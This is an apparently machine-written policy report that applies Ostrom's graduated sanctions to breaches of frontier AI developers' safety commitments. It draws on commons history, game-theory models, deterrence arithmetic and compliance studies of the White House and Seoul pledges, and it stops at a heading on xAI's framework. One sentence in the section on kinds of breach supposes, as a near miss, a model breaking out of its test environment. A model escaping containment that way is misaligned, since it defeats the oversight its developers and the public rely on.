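# Graduated sanctions for breaches of frontier AI safety commitments

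## What graduated sanctions are, and what AI developers have promised

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and become harsher when breaches are more serious or repeated. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) found them in pastures, forests and irrigation systems that groups of users had run for centuries without dividing them into private plots or handing them to the state. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, have made public promises about how they will test, secure and release those models. The right response to a broken promise is still largely unsettled, and the commons Ostrom studied offer one worked-out answer.

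Castellón, in eastern Spain, is one of Ostrom's best-documented cases. In the fifteenth century, roughly 1,000 households took water from shared canals in a fixed rotation. Two of the district's books of fines survive, and Ostrom takes her figures from a study of them by the historian Thomas Glick. The books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Hired guards brought about two-thirds of the cases, and other farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water out of turn or without a right to it. The others were harms to neighbours, such as flooding a road or wasting water. The regulations allowed heavy fines, but in practice offenders paid "a few pennies at the most". Fines varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

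Ostrom makes a rough estimate of how well this worked. If the rotation took about two weeks, each irrigator had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances across the district. About 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some, but even four times the recorded rate would be only about 3%. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear in that year's book only once. Theft was tempting, since a stolen turn in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop.

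The Japanese mountain villages that Margaret McKean studied, and that Ostrom also draws on, show the harsher penalties in such a system more clearly. Detectives on horseback patrolled the common forests and meadows. For an occasional infraction, the detective might demand cash and sake, which he kept. The village also confiscated the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a book chapter on the website of the United Nations food agency, uses McKean's account to describe the more severe penalties. If the offence was serious or the apology poor, the head of the household or the temple priest had to apologise and offer a larger fine. The next penalty was ostracism, which began with social contact and spread to economic dealings if the offender showed no remorse. The final penalty was banishment.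 An ordered set of penalties like this is called a penalty ladder, and each step is a rung.

Graduated sanctions are the fifth of eight "design principles" that Ostrom drew from long-lived commons. Users who break the rules are likely to face penalties that depend on "the seriousness and context of the offense", imposed by other users, officials accountable to the users, or both. She called the list "quite speculative" and declined to say that every principle was necessary. Her cases, which she chose because they had lasted, show that low first fines can coexist with centuries of good order. The claim that the fines helped produce that order rests on her reasoning about incentives.

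### Why the first penalty is low

That reasoning starts from quasi-voluntary compliance, a term Ostrom borrows from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them, but they know that evaders face coercion if caught, and their willingness depends on believing that other people are paying too. Irrigators are in much the same position. They wait their turn as long as they think their neighbours are waiting theirs, because nobody wants to be the only one following the rules.

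On this view, a small fine works mainly by making it known that the offender was caught. Being caught stops the theft. The offender also learns that others in his place would be caught, so he has less reason to suspect that everyone cheats. He loses some of his reputation for reliability too, which may matter more to him than the money.

A heavy first fine adds little to this and can do harm. A farmer may break a rule by mistake or because his crop is dying, and a harsh punishment may make him resent rules he had followed until then. The neighbour who catches him knows that he could himself be in the same trouble next year. But Ostrom expects penalties to rise for repeated cheating, because it gives everyone else reason to think that only fools comply.

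Game theorists usually model a commons as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no graduated sanctions. Each player gains by cheating in any one round, although all do better if nobody cheats. Players have only two moves, so they cannot make enquiries or give warnings or mild threats, and can punish a cheat only by ceasing to cooperate themselves. According to FAO's chapter, this punishes everyone in a large group, and cooperation can collapse altogether if players make mistakes often enough. Ostrom adds that she never saw such a collapse in her cases. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody was sneaking into the commons at night to cut wood, and almost everybody knew it. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy and because they thought the trouble would pass without lasting harm to the forest. The offenders tried to take only what they desperately needed.

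### What low penalties depend on

Monitoring has to take little effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer is already waiting at his gate and sees at once if the man before him runs over time. The Japanese villages closed the mountain except on set days, so anyone a detective found there on another day was breaking the rules. Where monitoring took more labour, communities paid for it out of the fines. The accuser in Castellón kept a third of the fine, and in the Swiss village of Törbel the official who punished farmers for grazing too many cows kept half. According to FAO's chapter, sea fisheries, forests and groundwater are much harder to monitor, even for small groups.

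The same people also have to go on dealing with one another. A farmer who expects to take 25 turns a year beside the same neighbours has a reputation to protect, so even a mild penalty can influence his later conduct. Expulsion, the harshest sanction, doesn't frighten an offender whose departure would leave the others worse off, because he can bargain for forgiveness. According to FAO's chapter, this is a limited problem on an overcrowded commons, where the remaining users may be glad to see him go, and a larger one where maintenance or guard duty needs every member.

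The most important condition for this report is that each breach does only a small harm, separate from the rest. A farmer who takes water out of turn hurts a neighbour's crop but leaves the canal intact. Ostrom records an exception in the village of Shiwa, where during a severe drought a single farmer who broke a dike could gain a great deal and do great harm to the others. The guards were tempted too. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over, rather than waiting to fine a first offender.

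Finally, the monitors have to answer to the users, which is Ostrom's fourth principle. In Valencia, the chief officer of each canal had to farm land on it himself, and any farmer could challenge his decisions before a weekly water court. There is some comparative evidence that this matters. FAO's chapter cites S. Y. Tang's survey of irrigation systems, mostly in Asia, in which users routinely kept the rules in 13 of 14 farmer-owned systems with guards and in only 5 of 11 without. Guards were less effective in government-owned systems, where users routinely kept the rules in 7 of 11 systems with guards, and Tang found that government-hired guards were less likely to impose penalties. He did not control for the size of the systems, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

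### The kinds of safety commitment

Research on AI has made little use of Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a taxonomy of AI resources under collective governance, such as data cooperatives and shared pools of computing power. It finds that graduated sanctions are the least developed of Ostrom's principles in that field, and it lists enforcement tools that are "graduated rather than binary" first on its research agenda. Frontier developers' safety promises differ from data cooperatives, and what a penalty could apply to depends on the form of the promise.

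Some commitments are joint pledges to governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to a common text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The text contains no penalty for breaking these pledges. It also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly. Seventeen Chinese companies made separate pledges in December 2024 through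 a national industry alliance.

The safety framework itself is a second kind of promise, which a company writes and applies to itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Most frameworks are built around a conditional rule that if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of them. A developer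 that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

The Carnegie Endowment's primer presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever come, since the burdensome safeguards are required only if the capability arrives. But these commitments leave a lot to judgement. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build a real weapon with a model's help, so developers rely on easier proxy tests and may leave a safety margin. Testers can also underestimate a model if they prompt it badly or give it too few tools. The required safeguards can be vague as well. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework listed possible safeguards and left the company to choose among them case by case. A breach is therefore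 harder to prove than theft from a canal, because an outsider may have to dispute both whether the threshold was crossed and whether the safeguard was good enough.

Many frameworks require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's version, in which the company must have security controls and safeguards in place at the "High" capability level, and must halt further development at "Critical" until those protections meet a stricter standard. Graduated sanctions would instead increase with the company's misconduct, and someone other than the company would need to impose them.

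The third kind of promise is one that a law makes binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so a company that departs from its own framework may be breaking the law. The European Union's AI Act sets safety duties for providers of general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say how these laws would change what developers do.

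Monitoring is limited under all of these arrangements. Bengio and colleagues report that there is still little outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. They also cite a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly.

### Kinds of breach, and who can penalise them

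A missed commitment is a promise still in force that the developer did not keep, or kept late. For example, a company that promises a framework by February and publishes it in May has missed a commitment, which anyone can verify from the dates. A weakened commitment is a promise that the developer rewrote to require less, so that later conduct no longer breaks it. Anthropic did this in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

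Weakening a framework is hard to penalise because frameworks are designed to be revised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then published. All twelve provided for their own revision, whereas eight set conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development. Allowing changes is sensible because the tests are new and the first thresholds were partly guesswork. Users of the commons Ostrom studied also changed their rules, but they did so collectively. In Törbel all the citizens voted on the statutes, and in Valencia 84 irrigators met in 1435 to approve the regulations for two canals. No farmer could lengthen his own turn by changing the rule himself, but a developer can weaken its own framework, subject to any explanation it has promised to give and, in some places, to the law.

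A procedural breach also differs from a near miss. A procedural breach is a failure to carry out a promised step, such as publishing a risk assessment, whether or not harm follows. Similarly, a detective who found someone on a closed mountain in Japan did not need to prove damage to the forest. A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but shows how a far larger harm could occur. A company may skip a test on a model that proves harmless, and a model may break out of a test environment even though its developer kept every promise. The mildest sanctions suit procedural breaches, which are fairly easy to establish and can happen well before any disaster. Near misses are better evidence of danger but often weaker evidence of fault, and penalizing them heavily gives companies a reason to keep them secret.

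Several groups can penalise an AI developer, whereas in a Japanese village one community controlled every penalty, from the bottle of sake to banishment. Other developers can criticise a company publicly, stop sharing safety information with it, or suspend it from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Governments can warn a company, fine it where the law allows, cancel its contracts, or restrict the release of a model. Investors can press management for changes, vote against directors where they have votes, or refuse to invest more. Members of the public can publicise a breach, cancel their subscriptions, or sue if they have suffered harm.

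## Do small first penalties work when the first serious breach may be unrecoverable?

A group that sets a low first fine accepts that some people will break a rule once. On a shared canal, a neighbour loses some water as a result. But a frontier AI developer's first serious breach might cause unrecoverable harm, and a heavier fine for the second breach would then come too late. Researchers have studied graduated sanctions through archives, laboratory games and mathematical models, but mostly in groups that could survive their early mistakes.

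### Evidence from archives and experiments

Graduated sanctions seem to have been rarer in historical commons than Ostrom's design principles suggest. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, coded the written rules of 24 commons over several centuries, ten in the Netherlands and seven each in Spain and England. About 42% of Dutch rules and 45% of Spanish rules carried a sanction, against 79% in England, where manorial courts had more control over the commons and the users had less. Graduated sanctions made up 7% of sanctions in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and none in England. Spanish commons more often varied the fine with the circumstances of the offence or the status of the offender. De Moor and colleagues conclude that they cannot assign graduated sanctions an important role, let alone a decisive one.

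Where penalty ladders did exist, they could be steep. In the Dutch common of Raalterwoold in 1806, the fine for collecting manure was 2 guilders for the first offence, 6 for the second and 12 for every later one. In Coevorden, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder. He paid a second if he had not branded them within eight days, and after that he lost the animals.

Coevorden had 99 graduated sanctions, more than any other Dutch common in the study, and 25 of them concerned three duties: branding horses, burying dead animals properly, and maintaining fences and ditches. De Moor and colleagues explain that neglecting these duties immediately threatened crops and livestock. All three duties are also precautions, so the common could fine a careless owner before any animal fell sick or any crop was lost. Dutch commoners also attached sanctions more often to rules about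 resources dug from the ground, which do not grow back, but the English commons showed no such pattern.

The archives probably understate how lenient these communities were, because they record only formal penalties and not, for example, a scolding from a neighbour. Written fines could also be heavier than the fines people paid, as in Castellón.

Laboratory evidence is more favorable to graduated sanctions. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) had participants play a game in which they shared a limited resource and could sanction one another. Some groups used graduated sanctions, which depended on the offender's history, and others used strict ones, which did not. According to *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), graduated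 sanctions turned out to be more effective than strict ones in the long term, under specific conditions. But a long-term advantage is of little use to a group that may not survive the first few rounds.

The same difficulty affects an experiment on how groups learn to enforce rules. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024), 288 students managed a simulated resource for real money. Their groups began with no enforcement, lax enforcement, or penalties that members could impose on each other without being able to talk. Half the groups then received guidance on discussing whether and why to punish. The guided groups learned from the earlier failure and built better systems, for example by coordinating their sanctions. Unguided groups tended to keep their initial misconceptions and either dropped enforcement or made it cruder.

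DeCaro and colleagues also found that groups starting with no enforcement or lax enforcement soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, which then kept them from discovering how enforcement could improve the result. AI developers' voluntary commitments could have a similar effect, although a student game is weak evidence for that. The students could recover from early failures, which AI developers may not be able to do. Developers might learn the value of enforcement from a near miss, without intolerable harm, provided that the developer involved discloses it.

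### Models of graduated punishment

Theoretical work gives some reasons a graduated scale might work better than a fixed fine. In *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, Iwasa and Lee (2013) found that a fine that grew with the offence could produce the highest total payoff for a group. Zosh and colleagues report that graduated sanctions performed best in this model when reports of misconduct were rarely wrong and people differed in how strongly they responded to differences in payoff. Frontier developers may well differ in that way, but reports about them are hard to verify. The model also assumes that punishing costs nothing.

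Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, added the cost of punishing and the possibility of losing everything. In their main example, each player in a group of four starts with an endowment of 1 and can contribute 0.1 to a common effort, such as cutting carbon emissions. If fewer than three contribute, everyone in the group faces a given risk of losing all they have left. Some contributors also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines the others.

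Under the strict policy, the fine is always 0.3 and the tax 0.03. Under the graduated policy, both rise with the number of non-contributors in the group. A player's own record doesn't affect either amount, so the policy graduates sanctions by seriousness but not by repetition.

Graduating both the fine and the tax more than tripled the groups' success when the risk was low. With graduated fines alone, more players contributed, but few wanted to pay for enforcement. Graduated taxes eased that problem because enforcers paid very little when there were few players to punish. Several small institutions also did better than one global institution. Most of the advantage over strict fines appeared when the risk was low, but high risk matters at least as much when the harm is unrecoverable.

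Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it about unrecoverable harm. First, the game continues after a group loses everything. Players copy strategies that earn more on average across many groups, so the population can learn from the groups that fail. Second, the lowest fine isn't small. The model's formula implies that a lone non-contributor pays roughly 0.2, about twice what he saves. A second non-contributor puts the group below its target, and the fine then rises almost to its maximum. Couto and colleagues therefore tested a scale that removes the profit from the first offence and becomes much harsher once the group is in danger.

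Their result also depends on the game. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) let players vary how much they contributed and how harshly they punished. Couto and colleagues report that, in that work, strict punishment was more effective than graduated punishment when players played a prisoner's dilemma on a network.

Zosh and colleagues instead used a simulation to choose the fines. Four users each take between 0 and 5 units from a shared resource. Each unit benefits the user who takes it, but all four share a loss that grows faster as the average amount taken rises. The group does best if everyone takes 2, but selfish users learn to take 5. A simulated planner then tries different sets of fines, with no fine above 10, to find which set gives the highest total welfare.

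| Fines for taking more than 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum for perfectly rational users | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 |
| Planner's choice when fines are lost to the group | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 |
| Planner's choice when the group shares the fines | 0.80 | 10 | 9.99 |

When the group loses the money from fines, every fine reduces welfare, so the planner keeps most fines low and saves the maximum for the worst offence. When the group shares the money, a harsh fine costs it nothing overall, so the planner sets nearly draconian fines. By this logic, a government that puts a developer's fine to good use can be harsher than one whose sanction destroys something useful, for example by taking a valuable product off the market.

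Even with shared fines, the planner set only a small fine for taking 3 units. The simulated users assumed that similar choices have similar consequences, so a huge fine for taking 3 could have deterred them from taking 2, the right amount. Similarly, a harsh fine for an error in a safety report might lead developers to publish less detail.

The theoretical minimum fines recovered only about 15% of the welfare that selfish behaviour destroyed, while the planner's graduated-looking scale recovered about 91%. Users who learn by trial and error keep testing bad choices unless the fines are high enough to deter them. When users instead voted between two parties' proposals, the winning fines followed no graduated pattern and recovered about 81%.

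All these runs relied on repeated trial and error, and the planner did not track repeat offenders. In every case, the planner's fine for even the smallest offence exceeded the gain from it. The models of Couto and Zosh therefore support penalties that are low for minor offences and high for grave ones, but not a first penalty that leaves the offender with a profit.

### Pledges in a model of an AI race

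*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two AI developers racing for a large prize over many rounds. Taking precautions costs money. A developer that skips them is 50% faster in the main example, but it risks a disaster in which it loses all its winnings.

At that speed, the two developers do better by skipping precautions if the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, they learn to take precautions without outside pressure. Between these values, both would do better by taking precautions, but developers who copy whoever earns most end up skipping them. In the model, only this middle range requires enforcement.

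Han and colleagues then let developers pledge before the race to act safely. A pledge takes effect only if both developers agree, and only a developer that breaks it can be sanctioned. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the sanction, which slows the violator down. In the middle range, this arrangement reduced unsafe conduct more than punishment without pledges did. It also avoided punishing openly risky developers at low levels of risk, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

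The strength of the sanction mattered in the model. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledged safety and cheated. An institution that took away only half as much speed got weaker results in the middle range. Because the sanction did not grow with repeated breaches, the model supports enforcing pledges but doesn't test whether penalties should start small. It also suggests that slowing a developer down could be a useful alternative to a fine, since in a race the delay removes part of what the developer gained from the breach.

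The model fits unrecoverable harm poorly because it assumes that outsiders lose nothing in a disaster. With a 20% chance of disaster, skipping precautions is the better choice in the model for the two developers combined, but this could easily reverse if the disaster also killed people outside the companies. In the model, if a rival refuses to pledge, developers that have pledged protect themselves by skipping precautions too. This removes the rival's advantage, but in a dangerous race it would double the number of developers taking the risk.

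### The deterrence condition

The standard economic condition for deterrence makes the problem with a small first fine easier to see. A developer that cares only about money, and does not mind uncertainty, will keep a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

As an illustration, suppose a developer gains 10 from each breach, a regulator detects half of all breaches, and penalties rise in three steps from 4 to 20 to 100.

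| Earlier fines | Next fine | Expected fine per breach | Gain minus expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Two | 100 | 50 | −40 |

While its record is clean, the developer gains 8 on average from each breach. After one fine, it breaks even on further breaches, so it has no financial reason to stop. Breaches become unprofitable only at the third rung.

A regulator that detects half of all breaches needs four breaches, on average, to catch the developer twice. Those breaches bring in 40 and cost 24 in fines, so the developer finishes 16 ahead, even if it foresaw the whole ladder of penalties from the start. This might be acceptable over many small breaches, because the developer does eventually stop.

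Suppose that each breach also has a 5% chance of causing unrecoverable harm. The chance that all four pass safely is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of unrecoverable harm before the third rung takes effect. Some developers would reach that rung sooner and others later, and averaging over them gives about 18.1%. Even if the regulator caught the first two breaches, the chance would be 9.75%. Among five developers that each started with a clean record, the chance of at least one case of unrecoverable harm would be about 63%, assuming that their risks were independent.

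Better monitoring alone would not make the first fine an effective deterrent. Even if the regulator caught every breach, a fine of 4 would still be less than the gain of 10. At the original detection rate, the first fine would have to be above 20 for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

The pennies that offenders paid in Castellón also seem to fail this test, since a stolen turn of water could save a crop. But the simple formula leaves out two things, the first of which is reputation. If a developer that is caught loses something besides the fine, such as customers or the trust of its staff, that loss counts towards the penalty. With a fine of 4 and a 50% chance of detection, the reputational loss would have to be more than 16 to deter a breach.

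Detection can also take away the gain. A farmer whose neighbour catches him at the gate loses the water he was trying to steal. If detection always cancelled the developer's gain of 10, a fine of 4 would be enough once the regulator caught more than about 71% of breaches. At 90% detection, the developer would expect to gain 1 and pay 3.6 in fines. Small fines can therefore work where regulators reliably catch offenders in the act. But a developer that releases a model without a promised test may already have won customers by the time anyone notices, and it keeps that gain unless someone makes it withdraw the model.

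### When nobody can collect the fine

A fine requires a working authority to impose it and a surviving company to pay it. After the worst kinds of AI disaster, there might be neither. In that case, the threat of even a very large fine would not help prevent the disaster.

A serious breach would often harm the company too, which gives it a reason for caution apart from fines. In the worked example, a developer with a clean record gains 8 from each breach after subtracting the expected fine. If it believed each breach had a 5% chance of destroying the company, it would comply once it valued its own survival at more than 160. A developer that breaks the rule anyway probably thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects a rival to take the same risk if it holds back. It also counts only its own losses, which may be a tiny fraction of the total.

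After a less severe disaster, the company may survive but be unable to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company cannot lose more money than it has, so its incentive to take care stops growing once the possible harm exceeds its assets.

If a disaster has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 1,000,000 and the developer has assets of 1,000, the expected harm is 50,000, but the developer expects to pay at most 50. It will therefore refuse to spend 500 on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard is worth a hundred times that amount to society.

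The same limit restricts how far fines can escalate. A developer with assets of 60 can't pay the third fine, which is 100. Poor detection makes the problem worse because deterrence then requires a larger fine. If the regulator caught one breach in 200, deterring a breach that gains the developer 10 would require a fine above 2,000, more than twice what even the developer with assets of 1,000 could pay.

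The judgment-proof problem is less serious for ordinary procedural breaches. A large developer can easily pay a fine that exceeds what it saves by publishing a report late. Such penalties also apply while the company and the regulator still exist. This is the main reason to attach penalties to precautions. Some proposals go further by charging developers for near misses or requiring approval before release.

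### Grading penalties by warning signs

Defenders of graduated sanctions can reply that the worked example treats every breach as equally dangerous. Most breaches of safety commitments are probably procedural and recoverable, such as a framework published late or a missed security review deadline, and don't need a harsh response.

First penalties can instead be higher for breaches that come closer to causing serious harm, whether or not any harm occurs. Suppose that a late report saves a developer 1, skipping a test of dangerous capabilities saves 10, and releasing a dangerous model without the promised safeguard brings in 50. If half of breaches are detected, the first fines must exceed 2, 20 and 100 to outweigh these gains. A regulator could set them at 3, 25 and 120 and raise each one for repeated breaches. The first fine for a late report would still be small, but a developer could not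 expect to profit from its first dangerous release.

This resembles the models of Couto and Zosh, in which the smallest offence brings a modest fine and the penalty rises sharply as the danger grows. It also has a precedent in Coevorden, where an owner could lose an unbranded horse even if no one showed that it had damaged a crop. Graduated sanctions in this form don't need an earlier disaster to justify a severe penalty.

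The difficulty is classifying the breach correctly. A skipped test may look like a minor procedural breach because nobody knows what it would have shown. But even if the model turns out to be harmless, the developer took a risk that it had promised to measure. A developer that reports a completed test late at least had the results when it made its decision. A sensible scale would therefore treat a skipped test as much more serious than a late report, even if an outsider sees only a missing document in both cases.

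Warning signs also have to appear in time. A developer might publish every report punctually and then commit a grave breach as its first offence. A scale based on seriousness still allows a large fine for that, whereas one based only on repetition would start with the smallest penalty. Neither scale can do much if the tests underestimate the model and everyone believes it is below the danger threshold, because the developer may then cause the harm without breaking any commitment.

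### Problems with a harsh first penalty

A very large first fine can remove the profit that a small one leaves, but it can also lead developers to hide their breaches. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a breach, and the regulator detects half of all breaches when the fine is 25. The expected fine is 12.5, so the breach is unprofitable. The regulator then raises the fine to 100, and developers respond by keeping fewer records and discouraging staff from speaking up. If detection drops to 8%, the expected fine falls to 8 and the breach becomes profitable again.

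Whether detection would fall that far is an empirical question that the models above don't test. Couto and colleagues let the institution fine every non-contributor it covers, and Zosh and colleagues assume perfect detection. The concern is reasonable for AI because the companies hold much of the evidence internally. Concealment would also stop other developers from learning about near misses.

Reducing the fine for developers that report their own breaches can weaken the incentive to hide them. With a fine of 25 and a 50% chance of detection, a developer that stays silent expects to pay 12.5. A fine of 11 for self-reporting would cost it less than that, but still more than the 10 it gained from the breach. A fine below 10 would produce more confessions but make planned breaches profitable. Small first penalties therefore make the most sense for developers that broke the rule by mistake and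 reported it promptly.

A uniformly harsh scale also removes the reason to stop at a small breach. In a 1970 article on law enforcement, George Stigler, another economist, used the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. If a skipped test and an unsafe release both brought a fine of 120, a developer that had already skipped the test, perhaps by mistake, would face the same expected fine of 60 whether or not it released the unsafe model. Releasing it would raise the developer's gain from 10 to 50.

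With fines of 25 and 120, the larger breach raises the expected fine from 12.5 to 60. That increase of 47.5 is more than the extra gain of 40, so the developer has a reason to stop at the smaller breach. The judgment-proof problem can undo this as well. If the developer owned only 60, the expected fine for the larger breach could be at most 30, an increase of 17.5, and the larger breach would be more profitable.

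Marginal deterrence is a good reason to penalize grave breaches more heavily than minor ones. But it does not show that the lowest penalty should be smaller than what the developer gains from the breach. It also does not apply once a developer has caused unrecoverable harm, because it is then too late for a threat to persuade the developer to stop before causing it.

### Assumptions that decide the question

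Whether small first penalties work depends mostly on how likely a typical breach is to cause unrecoverable harm. If the chance is 5%, waiting for four breaches before imposing a heavy penalty is reckless. If it is one in 100,000, four breaches carry a chance of about 0.004%, and a lenient start could be worthwhile if it brings more honest reporting. Nobody has measured this chance for frontier AI. It surely differs between a late report and an unsafe release, so a single average for all breaches would hide the few dangerous ones.

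The case for leniency also depends on what happens after detection. A small fine can work if publicity harms the developer far more than the fine does, or if a regulator can promptly remove the gain by making the developer withdraw a model. It fails if the developer keeps its customers and its lead over rivals. The record of broken AI commitments can help show whether publicity has done enough harm to make up for weak formal penalties.

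The risk that developers will hide breaches limits how harsh the first penalty can be. If they could easily hide most breaches, a regulator would have to rely more on developers reporting their own breaches and on protection for staff who report misconduct. A regulator with its own access to test records could raise the first fine with less risk of encouraging concealment.

On present evidence, low first penalties are defensible for procedural breaches that don't affect the safety decision. For a skipped test or an unsafe release, the first penalty should exceed what the company gains, even after allowing for the chance that nobody notices the breach. If a single breach could cause unrecoverable harm too large for any company to pay for, even a severe fine gives too little protection, and the sanction has to take effect before the model is trained or released.

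## Missed promises to governments, 2023 to 2025

Small penalties can deter a developer if bad publicity also harms it enough. The promises that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024 are a good test of this, because bad publicity was the only penalty for missing them. Several companies missed them, and outside groups recorded which ones delivered late or not at all.

### What the companies promised

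In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first four commitments were to search models for dangerous capabilities through simulated attacks (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four were to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

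The scope of these promises was unclear. The July version covered models more powerful than any yet released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

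At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the UK government replied that the new voluntary agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves". The US government also relied on a voluntary accord as late as September 2026.

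The Seoul commitments set one firm deadline, which required signatories to produce their safety frameworks by the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. The other duties had no date. The signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part. They could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the benefit to society.

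### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered all 30 for each of the sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

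The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, did worst with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership may not be the cause, since the forum's members also build the most capable models.

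The weakest area was the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because even if all five companies that scored above zero had reached 66.7%, the average would be only 20.8%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero.

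Companies did well where a promise suited their commercial interests. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. The highest average score, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated content, is misleading because companies without audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%.

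These scores measure disclosure rather than compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof that they had kept their commitments. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may have kept its promise in private. Companies also have a good reason to keep some details of their weight security secret, since these could help a thief. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

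The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company could score well for things it would have done anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues think the first group more likely scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

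Publicity works as a penalty only if people agree that a company broke a commitment. The vague wording of the White House commitments made that difficult. One committed companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as doing so. Two researchers working from the same documents disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, so a company will usually be able to dispute a bad score.

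### The Seoul deadline and xAI's late framework

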